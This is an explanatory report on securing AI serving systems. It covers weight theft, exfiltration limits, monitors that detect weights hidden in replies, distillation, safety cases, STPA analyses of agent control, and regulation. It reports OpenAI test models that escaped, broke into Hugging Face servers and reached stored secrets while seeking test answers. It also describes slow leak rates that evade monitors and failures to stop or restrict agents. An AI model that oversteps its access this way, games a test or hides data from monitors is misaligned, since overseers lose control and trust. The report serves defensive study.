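AI that finds and exploits flaws could make serving software more dangerous even if the software itself doesn't change. SANS reported in July 2026 that the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20% of the tasks on ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of this ability. Even at that rate, an attacker who tries ten unrelated flaws, each with a 15% chance of success, has about an 80% chance that at least one attempt works (1 − 0.85¹⁰). OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while being tested on ExploitGym, although a public model with its safeguards on would be harder to use this way.

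SANS considers the methods in that attack ordinary and thinks AI mainly changes the speed, scale and cost of attacks. Criminals are already trying to benefit. Atherton's list for the summer of 2026 includes a ransomware operation against a company's database, reportedly driven by a language model, and an intruder who reportedly used AI to help break into an Amazon cloud account for extortion. Two reported cases are weak evidence of how common such attacks are.

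Defenders can use the same abilities, and they can give a model all of their source code to check for flaws before release, while an attacker often sees only the running service. Claude Opus 4.7 found the caching bug in Claude Code that human reviewers had missed, once it could read the related code. Defensive AI makes mistakes too. Atherton lists a case in which a security company's AI-assisted report allegedly led to the blocking of web addresses belonging to the firm MeetingTV. Filters on commercial models can also hinder defenders, as they did at Hugging Face.

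Finding a flaw helps a defender only if the repair reaches the server before an attacker does. A large laboratory can search its private code with its best model and install a fix the same day, so AI may well make its serving stack safer. A small company that runs an open engine is worse off, because anyone can search the same code with a model and each published advisory shows attackers where to look. An attacker can act on an advisory within hours, as happened in the LMDeploy case, while a careful operator may need days to test a new version. Faster discovery will probably widen the gap between large laboratories and small companies unless the small companies can also automate their updates and tests.

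## What protects model weights from theft?

An engineer can repair a faulty cache or cancel a stolen key, but cannot undo the theft of model weights. The thief can run the model on other machines for as long as it is useful and can share the file with others.

Filters, monitoring and account limits run on the owner's servers, so none of them would apply to a stolen copy. The owner could not withdraw that copy, even after discovering that the model had a dangerous ability. The copy would keep the refusals the model learned in training, because they are part of the weights, but the thief could retrain it to weaken them.

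If someone stole a copy of a model's weights, the owner would still have the weights and could go on serving customers. The thief would not get customers' conversations, which sit in separate logs, or the code and data behind the next model. To use the weights, the thief would need only computing power and the model's architecture, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The structure of the weights may reveal the architecture.

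### Why serving exposes the weights

A company could protect an unused model by keeping it in an encrypted file on a disconnected machine. To answer a request, though, an inference engine needs the unencrypted weights in a chip's memory, and a popular service holds copies in the memory of many machines at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that those machines also have to exchange data with strangers, often hundreds of gigabytes a day. An intruder who can run code on an inference server, for instance through a flaw in its engine, is on a machine where the weights are readable.

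Many of these machines belong to other companies. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) report in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all rent chips from "neoclouds", newer firms that specialise in AI computing. From April to July 2026 they tested 25 neoclouds and found several where one customer could see information about others. At one, the key behind a monitoring dashboard gave access to every customer's logs and performance data, including those of banks and a national intelligence agency. At another, old software and bad settings let the testers run code in a second customer account that they had set up themselves. One of the real customers on that system was selling access to open models through OpenRouter.

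The leading laboratories are probably better protected than those customers. Nanos and colleagues say these laboratories rent whole machines instead of sharing them, treat the provider's network as untrusted and generally give the provider's staff read-only access. The providers have since fixed the flaws or confirmed in writing that they were fixing them. The testers work for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on this industry. They do not name the worst offenders, so outsiders cannot check those cases.

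### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. AI companies and researchers now commonly use this scale.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access rules, an access log, login with a second factor |
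| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, encryption in transit, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and dishonest employees | A restricted interface to the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, output limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
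| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation except for production use, eight independent layers |

In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, said that laboratories do not publicly state which security level they have reached. She added that researchers at some laboratories still kept weights on their own computers, though she expected this to become less common.

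Anthropic has published a security target for models that need its "ASL-3" protections. It assesses whether the weights are "highly protected" against thieves who do not work for a state, including criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. The policy also covers state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. This target is roughly RAND's third security level.

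The LessWrong post *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security* disputes that the company meets even this standard. One difficulty is how to treat staff at the data centres that host Claude, who may have physical access to the machines but no permission to see the weights. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without Anthropic's internal security assessments.

In March 2026, the task force published a first draft of requirements for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", sealed groups of machines within a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave would occupy a single building, run only code that staff had tested and signed, and have a physical limit on how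 fast data could leave.

Nothing in that network is open to the public. The design suits a laboratory that uses its best model for its own research, which the draft gives as a primary use, but the draft does not explain how to sell access to that model. RAND met the same difficulty in 2024, when it judged SL5 impossible at the time and called for more research into protecting models that serve customers. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

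### Access, encryption and a small interface

When fewer people can access the weights, there are fewer employees who could steal them and fewer passwords worth stealing. RAND also recommends keeping every copy on a few monitored systems and logging each sensitive action. These measures depend on a login system that identifies people correctly and a log that is complete. Customers may not notice gaps in a log, as the faults in Copilot's audit log showed. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

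Requiring two people to approve sensitive actions should stop a single dishonest insider, or an outsider with one stolen account. Anthropic listed this requirement among the protections it introduced in May 2025, along with controls on system changes and on the software that employees' computers may run. But the program that checks approvals is ordinary software, and if it failed open, as LiteLLM's login check did, one person could act alone. The requirement also helps less if an intruder has taken over two employees' computers, as happened at Binance.

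Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, so a stolen drive is useless without the key. This protection normally ends when the engine loads the model. Confidential computing extends it by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware, which can also prove to the owner what code it is running. This should prevent a data centre's staff from reading the weights in memory, but the owner has to trust the chip's maker and the code inside the protected area. That code includes the engine, which must be able to read the weights, so a flaw in the engine could still expose them.

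The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step, though RAND did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024. Some gaps remained in 2026. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code checks in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depended on a protected area in the computer's main processor. The draft standard requires the AI chip itself to control both, so that the weights stay safe even if an intruder controls the rest of the machine. Chipmakers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

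Most people who work with a model do not need its weights file. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends giving them an interface that can run or adjust the model but makes copying it difficult. The code behind that interface should be simple and depend on as little outside code as possible. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that, with a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability", meaning that every reachable piece of code is a risk even before anyone has found a bug in it.

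A general-purpose engine such as vLLM is far from having a small interface, since it includes loading code for many model families and uses outside libraries for images and video. A company that wanted one would have to drop many of those features or move them to machines that do not hold the weights.

### Limits on outgoing data

Another approach is to make it slow for an intruder who gets in to copy the weights out. Frontier models take up terabytes, while a single reply takes up very little. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes can leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than that over the network, whatever method they use.

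Anthropic introduced such limits with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The company expected to reach rates low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had already broken deep into its systems. It did not report that its limits were already that low.

The limit on outgoing data still works if the engine, the login system and the approval software have all failed. But if the limiter is a program, an intruder may be able to change its settings, so RAND wants the limit built into hardware from SL4 upwards. The SL5 draft makes it the last defence if every other measure fails. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately needs to leave. They suggest reducing that data further, for instance by removing a model's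 written reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave.

This assumption may fail for a busy public service. In an example from Rinberg and colleagues, a service running a one-terabyte model sends out one terabyte of data a day. An attacker who used all of that traffic could steal the weights in about a day, and a much lower limit would cut off paying customers. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it.

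Better compression could ease the conflict, because text usually compresses much further than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a future design in which the most capable model sends only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full reply. The stronger model could then have a far stricter limit, but customers would receive text written by the weaker one.

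### Checking replies for hidden data

An intruder who controlled an inference server might try to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies. Rinberg and colleagues designed a check for this based on how sampling works. The engine chooses tokens using random numbers that it computes from a starting value, called a seed. A second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore choose the same tokens, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding.

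In this system, a server between the engine and the customer logs each prompt, reply and seed. A separate verification server recomputes a random sample of the replies. For each token, it estimates the probability that rounding would produce the token the customer received. A reply with too many unlikely tokens goes to the security team.

This also limits how much hidden data could get through unnoticed. If the verifier would accept *Aₜ* tokens at position *t*, that position can carry at most log₂ *Aₜ* bits of hidden data, and the whole reply can carry at most Σₜ log₂ *Aₜ* bits.

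The researchers tested the method on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chats and replies of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that a thief could still use less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity. In the one-terabyte example, this would lengthen the theft from about a day to more than 200 days, by which time the model might have lost much of its value. The paper gives two rates for false alarms on normal tokens, below one in 100 in its abstract and one in 10,000 in its introduction, so it is unclear how many false alarms a security team would have to handle.

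Checking a reply takes less computing time than generating it, because the verifier processes the finished text in one pass instead of producing it token by token. The verifier also doesn't have to check every reply. If 1% of replies contained hidden data, a random sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one. The same comparison can also reveal accidental faults. It might have exposed the compiler bug that garbled Claude's replies in 2025, if the verifier did not have the same bug.

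The guarantee depends on other software. The verification server must be free of intruders, the logs must be complete, and outsiders must be unable to predict which replies the server will check. The method covers only the text of replies, not other ways out of a data centre, such as a developer's laptop or a stolen backup. It also does not protect against a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour. The tests used ordinary token-by-token generation, but many commercial services use faster methods that would require changes to the check.

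Rinberg and colleagues left open how an operator should combine weak evidence from many replies. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, offer an answer. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each reply by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*).

Here *A* is 1 if the reply contains a mismatch of a kind that rounding rarely causes, and 0 otherwise. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often normal replies contain such a mismatch. *λ* determines how strongly the monitor reacts, and the monitor sets it from earlier replies. On normal traffic, *A* averages no more than *q*, so the score does not tend to rise. The monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance that normal traffic triggers an alarm is at most 1%, however long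 the monitor runs. Half of that 1% allows for a bad estimate of *q*.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested this on four open models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 replies for each setting. The monitor never raised an alarm on normal traffic, and it detected the faster leaks in every stream after a median of 6 to 14 replies. When a better-informed attacker leaked data more slowly, detection depended on the model. At the two higher of three leak rates, the monitor caught every stream from Qwen3-32B but none from Qwen3-30B-A3B. It might have caught more in a longer test. The researchers conclude that leaking data this slowly would hinder the theft of a whole model but could still expose small secrets.

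They also tested the earlier method by raising an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous, which caused false alarms in nearly every stream of normal traffic. This comparison is a little harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues had not recommended that rule, but it shows that a promising score for single tokens is not enough to make a usable alarm. The newer monitor's estimates may become wrong after a change to the prompts, the model or the serving stack. An operator who upgraded vLLM to fix every serious flaw might have to recalibrate the monitor each time.

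Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of both papers, which shows that at least one leading laboratory is interested in the method, but not that Anthropic uses it on Claude.

### Access without the weights

Most incidents that companies and governments have confirmed since the start of 2025 involve access to a model rather than a copy of its weights. When thieves have taken keys from a LiteLLM gateway, the owner can shut them out by cancelling the keys. Anthropic likewise cut off the contractors who had reached Mythos Preview. Neither step would work against someone who had copied the weights.

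OpenAI's escaped test models got further into company systems than either group. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and reached hundreds of secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. An intruder with that much access to a developer's research systems would be well placed to look for weights, though these models were seeking the answers to their test.

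Companies can also imitate a model without breaking into any system. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the replies of an existing one, which gives it some of the original's abilities. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six China-based companies had done this on an industrial scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Encryption and limits on outgoing data do little against distillation, because the replies leave through normal customer accounts. Rinberg and colleagues recommend limiting how much each user can ask.

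A software flaw can make such imitation easier. In *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, Townsend (2026) reports that the security company Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens long conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another. Developers could use such traces to train a rival more cheaply, so the flaw put some of the model's value at risk without exposing its weights. Despite the word "stolen" in the headline, Townsend describes a demonstration by researchers.

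None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a leading laboratory's weights, but RAND counts one certain and one arguable leak among the most capable models of their time. It cites the leaks of a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The lack of a confirmed theft since then is only weak evidence that the defences work, because a company may not notice that someone has copied a file, or may choose not to announce it.

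### Costs and doubts

Stronger protection slows research. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it, and its experts most disputed the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Under the SL5 draft, staff would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. If only one laboratory adopted these rules, it could fall behind its competitors.

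Laboratories also depend on their suppliers. New security features in chips take years to develop, so a laboratory that wants them by 2028 has to persuade chipmakers well before then. Secure buildings also take years to construct. The draft calls for two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites, to limit reliance on any one company. Laboratories can't do the same with chips if only one manufacturer makes a suitable model.

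It is unclear whether any of this would stop a determined state. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND expected SL5 to need help from the national security community. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme to reach that level.

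Even partial protection has some value against a state, since a slower or more expensive theft gives the owner more time to notice. It would also help against a model that tried to copy itself out. The SL5 draft treats this as a form of insider threat but does not yet include measures designed specifically for it.

Even if a developer guarded its model weights perfectly, the knowledge of how to build them could still leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways outsiders could obtain the techniques behind advanced models. Some of these techniques are simple enough to pass on in a short conversation or read from a screen, so limiting outgoing data would not contain them. A state with enough chips could use the techniques to train a comparable model of its own.

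## How should a safety case cover the system around the model?

A company may have a filter, a monitor, strict access rules and a limit on outgoing data, and still not know whether they make its service safe enough. Engineers in other industries answer that question with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A chatbot's operating environment includes its router, caches and logs, so by this definition a safety case that covers only the model is incomplete.

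Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Other industries followed, including carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building. In a safety case, the operator of a plant explains why that particular plant is safe, instead of following the same fixed rules as every other operator. The operator must keep the case up to date from the first designs until the plant closes.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

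*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts of a safety case for an advanced model: objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Engineers usually write the objectives as claims and support each large claim with smaller ones.

The online shop's main claim might be that its assistant never shows a customer someone else's orders. The shop could argue that such a leak would happen only if the login system mistook one customer for another, a tool skipped its permission check or a cache returned the wrong entry, and that it has prevented each of these. Its evidence would be test results and code reviews. The case would also contain assumptions, which are statements it relies on without supporting them. One might be that the live servers run the same version the engineers tested.

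A safety case can easily leave out the argument that connects its evidence to its claim. Suppose a filter blocks 990 of 1,000 harmful test messages. This is good evidence about the filter, but a claim about the whole service also needs a reason to believe that customers' messages go through that filter. Many conventional flaws cause harm by breaking the link between a sound test result and the running service.

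### How AI templates treat the serving stack

Researchers have published several templates for AI safety cases. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues' *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) supports the claim that a model is not capable enough to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. A developer lists the ways the model could help an attacker, turns them into test tasks, and uses the model's scores as evidence for the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticize the template for supporting a claim about novel cyberattacks, at one point, with evidence but no argument linking that evidence to the claim.

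In an inability argument, the serving stack matters mainly during testing. A model that cannot help with a serious cyberattack adds no danger of that kind even if its filter breaks or someone steals its weights. But a software fault that makes the model perform worse on the test also makes it look safer. Pape and colleagues saw a model's mathematics score fall when it ran on one serving engine, and a similar drop on a hacking test could support a false claim of inability.

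Developers of the leading models can hardly make this argument about hacking now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face. For more dangerous systems, *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests arguing instead that the safeguards are effective, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. A case built on safeguards depends much more on ordinary software.

A 2025 template of this kind, *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case*, concerns an agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to leak the company's code. The template includes regular tests of the monitors and filters with made-up attacks, so its evidence covers the reliability of those safeguards. It examines the harness less closely. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examined the same scenario and described a failure in which the harness orders a reset,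 but a bug leaves the agent's memory in place and nothing confirms that the memory is gone. The Claude Code bug of spring 2026 was a real fault in the same sort of function, although in that case the harness deleted too much.

Safety analyses often treat weight security only as an assumption. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) starts by assuming that a company has some mix of the usual weight defences, such as limits on outgoing data and approval by several people. It adds that the company should disclose more about any control that an analysis relies on but outsiders cannot verify. According to Feakins and colleagues, engineers have traditionally written safety cases and security cases separately, despite some attempts to combine them. That separation makes little sense for an AI service, because any safety case that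 relies on filters also relies on nobody stealing the weights.

More broadly, Feakins and colleagues think most AI safety cases amount to saying that a system is safe because its developer found nothing wrong at release. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. The criticism applies even more strongly to serving software, which keeps changing after release, as it did during Anthropic's 2025 routing fault.

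### STPA, from losses to causes

Engineers need to know what could go wrong before they can write a good argument, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is one way to find out. Older methods mostly look for a part that breaks, while STPA looks at how people and programs control one another. This matters because a system can cause harm even when every part works as intended, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out.

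Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to an imaginary AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They based the company on public documents from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The analysis has these steps:

1. **Losses.** The analysts list the outcomes that the company most wants to avoid. There are six, including theft of its intellectual property and loss of human control over its code or infrastructure.
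2. **Hazards.** They then list states of the system that could lead to a loss in bad conditions. Two of the eight are that the agent has more permissions than its task needs, and that it acts faster than its overseers can respond. Reversing a hazard gives a rule for the system, for example that permissions must never exceed the task.
3. **Control structure.** The next step is a diagram of who can command what, and what information comes back. A safety and security team can stop the agent or replace its output. A software engineer can instruct it, stop it or change its permissions. The agent writes code and runs commands.
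4. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts ask whether harm could follow if someone failed to give it, gave it when it was not needed, gave it at the wrong time, or applied it for too long or too short a time. The safety team might, for instance, stop the agent only after it had produced something dangerous.
5. **Causes.** Finally, they ask why each unsafe action might happen. The person or program in charge may make a bad decision with good information, or have information that is wrong or late. The command may not get through, or it may arrive without having the expected effect.

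Ordinary software faults are among the recurring causes of failed attempts to restrict or stop an agent. An agent may keep its access after an engineer withdraws a permission, because it still holds a login token issued before the change. A stop command may go to the wrong copy of the agent, or fail because the connection is broken. Programs the agent started may keep running even after the agent is stopped. The engineer may not see any of these failures because the screen shows old information.

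Testing the model would not reveal the leftover token, since the token would work for any model in the same place. If the model is well behaved, the problem could go unnoticed because the model never uses the access it should have lost. The analysis also gives the company a specific check, which is whether the old token still works after each change of permissions.

Carlucci and colleagues used a related method for detecting gradual decline and found another problem. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring their internal agents after a session has ended, so a warning may arrive when the agent's code is already in use, even if the agent, the monitor and the reviewer have all worked as designed. With the same method, they also identified a risk involving the people who set the rules for the agent, the code review and the monitor. If these people relax all of the rules under the same pressure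 to work faster, safeguards that look independent will weaken together.

The analysis shows what could happen at a company of this kind, not what has happened. Carlucci and colleagues had no internal data, used a language model to suggest causes, and say that other analysts would probably produce a different list. They also studied an internal coding agent, whereas most publicly recorded incidents involve services open to customers.

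*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that wraps a language model in checks and uses it to write hazard analyses. Many services have a similar design. The hazards the paper identifies include a call to the model that no log records, results silently attributed to different model versions, and a report that the tool emails despite unresolved errors. All of these come from the software around the model, so a better model would not remove them.

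### A hypothetical filter that some requests never reach

Suppose the owner of a chat service claims that no more than 2% of harmful requests reach its model. Tests show that the input filter misses 1% of the harmful requests it checks. A routing fault then sends a share *s* of all requests to servers where the filter does not run. If harmful requests are as likely as others to take the wrong route, the share that reaches the model is

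*m* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.01.

Suppose a hypothetical service has a filter that misses 1% of what it should catch. If 0.8% of requests skip the filter, total misses are 0.008 + 0.992 × 0.01, or about 1.8%. If 16% skip it, total misses are about 16.8%. The 0.8% and 16% figures come from Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, which is not known to have let any request bypass a filter.

The owner's case might contain these claims:

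| Claim | Support in the original case | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 2% of harmful requests reach the model | The two claims below | True at 0.8% skipped, false at 16% |
| The filter misses no more than 1% of the harmful requests it checks | Tests on harmful messages | Still true |
| Every request goes through the filter | None (an assumption) | False |

Repeating the filter's tests would only reassure the owner, because the results are still as good as before. Improving the filter would barely help. If engineers cut its miss rate from 1% to 0.5% while 16% of requests were skipping it, total misses would fall only from 16.8% to 16.4%.

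By the same equation, total misses exceed 2% once slightly more than 1% of requests skip the filter, which gives the owner a limit to watch. At 0.8% the main claim is still true, but the margin is small, and one change to the router could make it false within an hour.

To support the claim about routing, the owner can match every reply from the model to a decision by the filter. The list of replies has to come from the inference engine or another independent source, because a request that skipped the filter will not appear in the filter's log. Checking a random sample takes less work. If the owner finds a filter decision for each of 300 randomly chosen replies, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of requests skip the filter (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

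But an average over the whole service can hide a serious gap. Anthropic's biological filters missed all the traffic on its contractor platforms, which might have been a small part of the total. The owner should therefore do the matching separately for each type of server and each way of reaching the model. The equation also assumes that people who send harmful requests do not know which route is unfiltered. Someone who found that route could send every request through it and avoid the filter entirely.

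The case also needs a rule for when to reopen it. A new model is one reason, but the routing claim in this example could fail without one. The owner should recheck that claim after any change to the router, the load balancing, the filter's settings or the groups of servers, and whenever the company gives a new set of people access. The owner should also recheck it if more than, say, one reply in 1,000 has no matching filter decision. Engineers may change some of these things every day, so a program would have to match replies to filter decisions automatically and alert a person only when the results no longer support the claim.

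### What the rules require in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish documents about their safety practices, but not a safety case for the running service. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, reviews its safeguards, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents.

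The framework also has to cover security for "unreleased model weights". The law does not define "unreleased", so it is unclear whether the term covers the weights of a model that customers can use but not download. Most leading commercial models are offered this way, and their weights are the most exposed to faults in serving software.

The law requires developers to publish a new report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. A change to a router or filter would probably not count. The law also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. This is reasonable in a law about models, but it leaves out cases such as a break-in through a badly protected tool server that any program could have caused.

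A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A theft of weights counts as an incident only once someone is hurt, and a thief might need months to do any harm with a stolen model, so the state could learn of the theft long after the best time to respond. The law allows an earlier report, but a company has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

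California may go further. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for baseline standards set by the government, independent testing during development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents these as proposals, and they are not yet law. The governor has already signed two bills to support outside checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

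New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as SB 53. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than in California. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027.

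In the European Union, duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of the most advanced models must deal with risks that include cybersecurity and loss of human control (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). Companies that build on another provider's model can complain to the Commission if that provider falls short on cybersecurity (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*).

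The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks them to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning the largest ones. As published in July 2025, it also asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. Barrett and colleagues quote its definition of loss of control: people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A broken stop command would meet that definition. But the causes the code lists, such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking, all concern the model, so a developer working through them could easily overlook the serving software.

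The Commission may struggle to check any of this closely. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

Because these laws are so general, much depends on what companies put in their own frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in theirs. In 2025, Mylius found that developers' frameworks described expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. Carlucci and colleagues looked at newer documents, including the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. These documents described access controls, sandboxes and monitoring in fair detail,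 but did not name anyone responsible for keeping the rules behind those controls up to date. They named a team that could allow a model's early use inside the company, but nobody with a matching power to cut back its use.

Developers may have people responsible for reviewing exceptions, even if public documents don't mention them. But an old setting could plausibly survive because nobody is responsible for it. A named person with a duty to review exceptions might have found the one that switched off Anthropic's filters for contractors.

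### Paperwork, scale and secrecy

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that exists only to approve a decision already made. AI researchers have raised the same worry. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. He also doubts that AI companies will manage to write cases that justify high confidence. A team that has to argue for safety by a launch date has an obvious reason not to look for evidence that would undermine its argument.

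Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case collects evidence about risks throughout development, so Greenblatt is mostly describing bad cases. That is true, but every industry that uses safety cases has bad ones. Including claims that can visibly fail gives better protection. In the filter example, the company would have to explain an unmatched reply however well its engineers had written the rest of the case. Someone whose own launch is not at stake also needs the power to delay a release when a claim fails.

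Covering a whole serving stack may also be too much work. Carlucci and colleagues analyzed an imaginary company with only three controllers and found about 250 ways for things to go wrong. They had to group these into 35 general types to make them usable, and they did not rank the types because they had no figures on how often each occurs. A real service has dozens of components, and its engineers change some of them every week.

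Mylius answers that a company can start with the losses it fears most and reuse much of the analysis for later products. In a pilot at Google, two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and fixing them "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if the analysis had been done earlier. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single pilot that Google ran and reported on its own service.

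A safety case also doesn't have to predict every bug, because there are far fewer things the system must always do than ways it could fail to do them. For example, matching replies to filter decisions will reveal a skipped filter whether the cause was a router, an expired certificate or an engineer's typo. This method works less well for faults that leave nothing to count, such as a cache that occasionally corrupts an answer.

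Publishing a detailed safety case could help attackers by revealing sandbox exceptions or the typical delay before anyone acts on an alert. Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing only totals and redacted figures and letting an auditor see everything in confidence. SB 53 already lets developers remove details for security reasons if they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

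Secrecy makes the public depend on the auditor. Incident reports under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act are exempt from public-records laws, although California will publish anonymous summaries each year from 2027. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California still has to settle how much detail a framework should contain. Some facts would help the public more than they would help an attacker. For example, a company could disclose that it matches every reply to a filter decision, how often the match fails, and when it last reopened its safety case, without revealing which route had the gap.

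## How can the deployed system be tested, and not only the model?

A safety case usually assumes that the live service behaves like the one its engineers tested. Evaluators typically load the weights into one inference engine on one kind of chip, then run test prompts without the company's system prompt or filters, on lightly loaded servers. Customers reach the same weights through a router, on several kinds of chip, perhaps at a lower numerical precision, and alongside thousands of other users' requests.

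The same model can score differently on set-ups that look equivalent. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares the same weights across chip types, numbers of chips and batch sizes. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics test varied by up to 9% across 12 set-ups, or about three of the test's 30 questions. Reasoning models are affected most, because a small rounding difference early on can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

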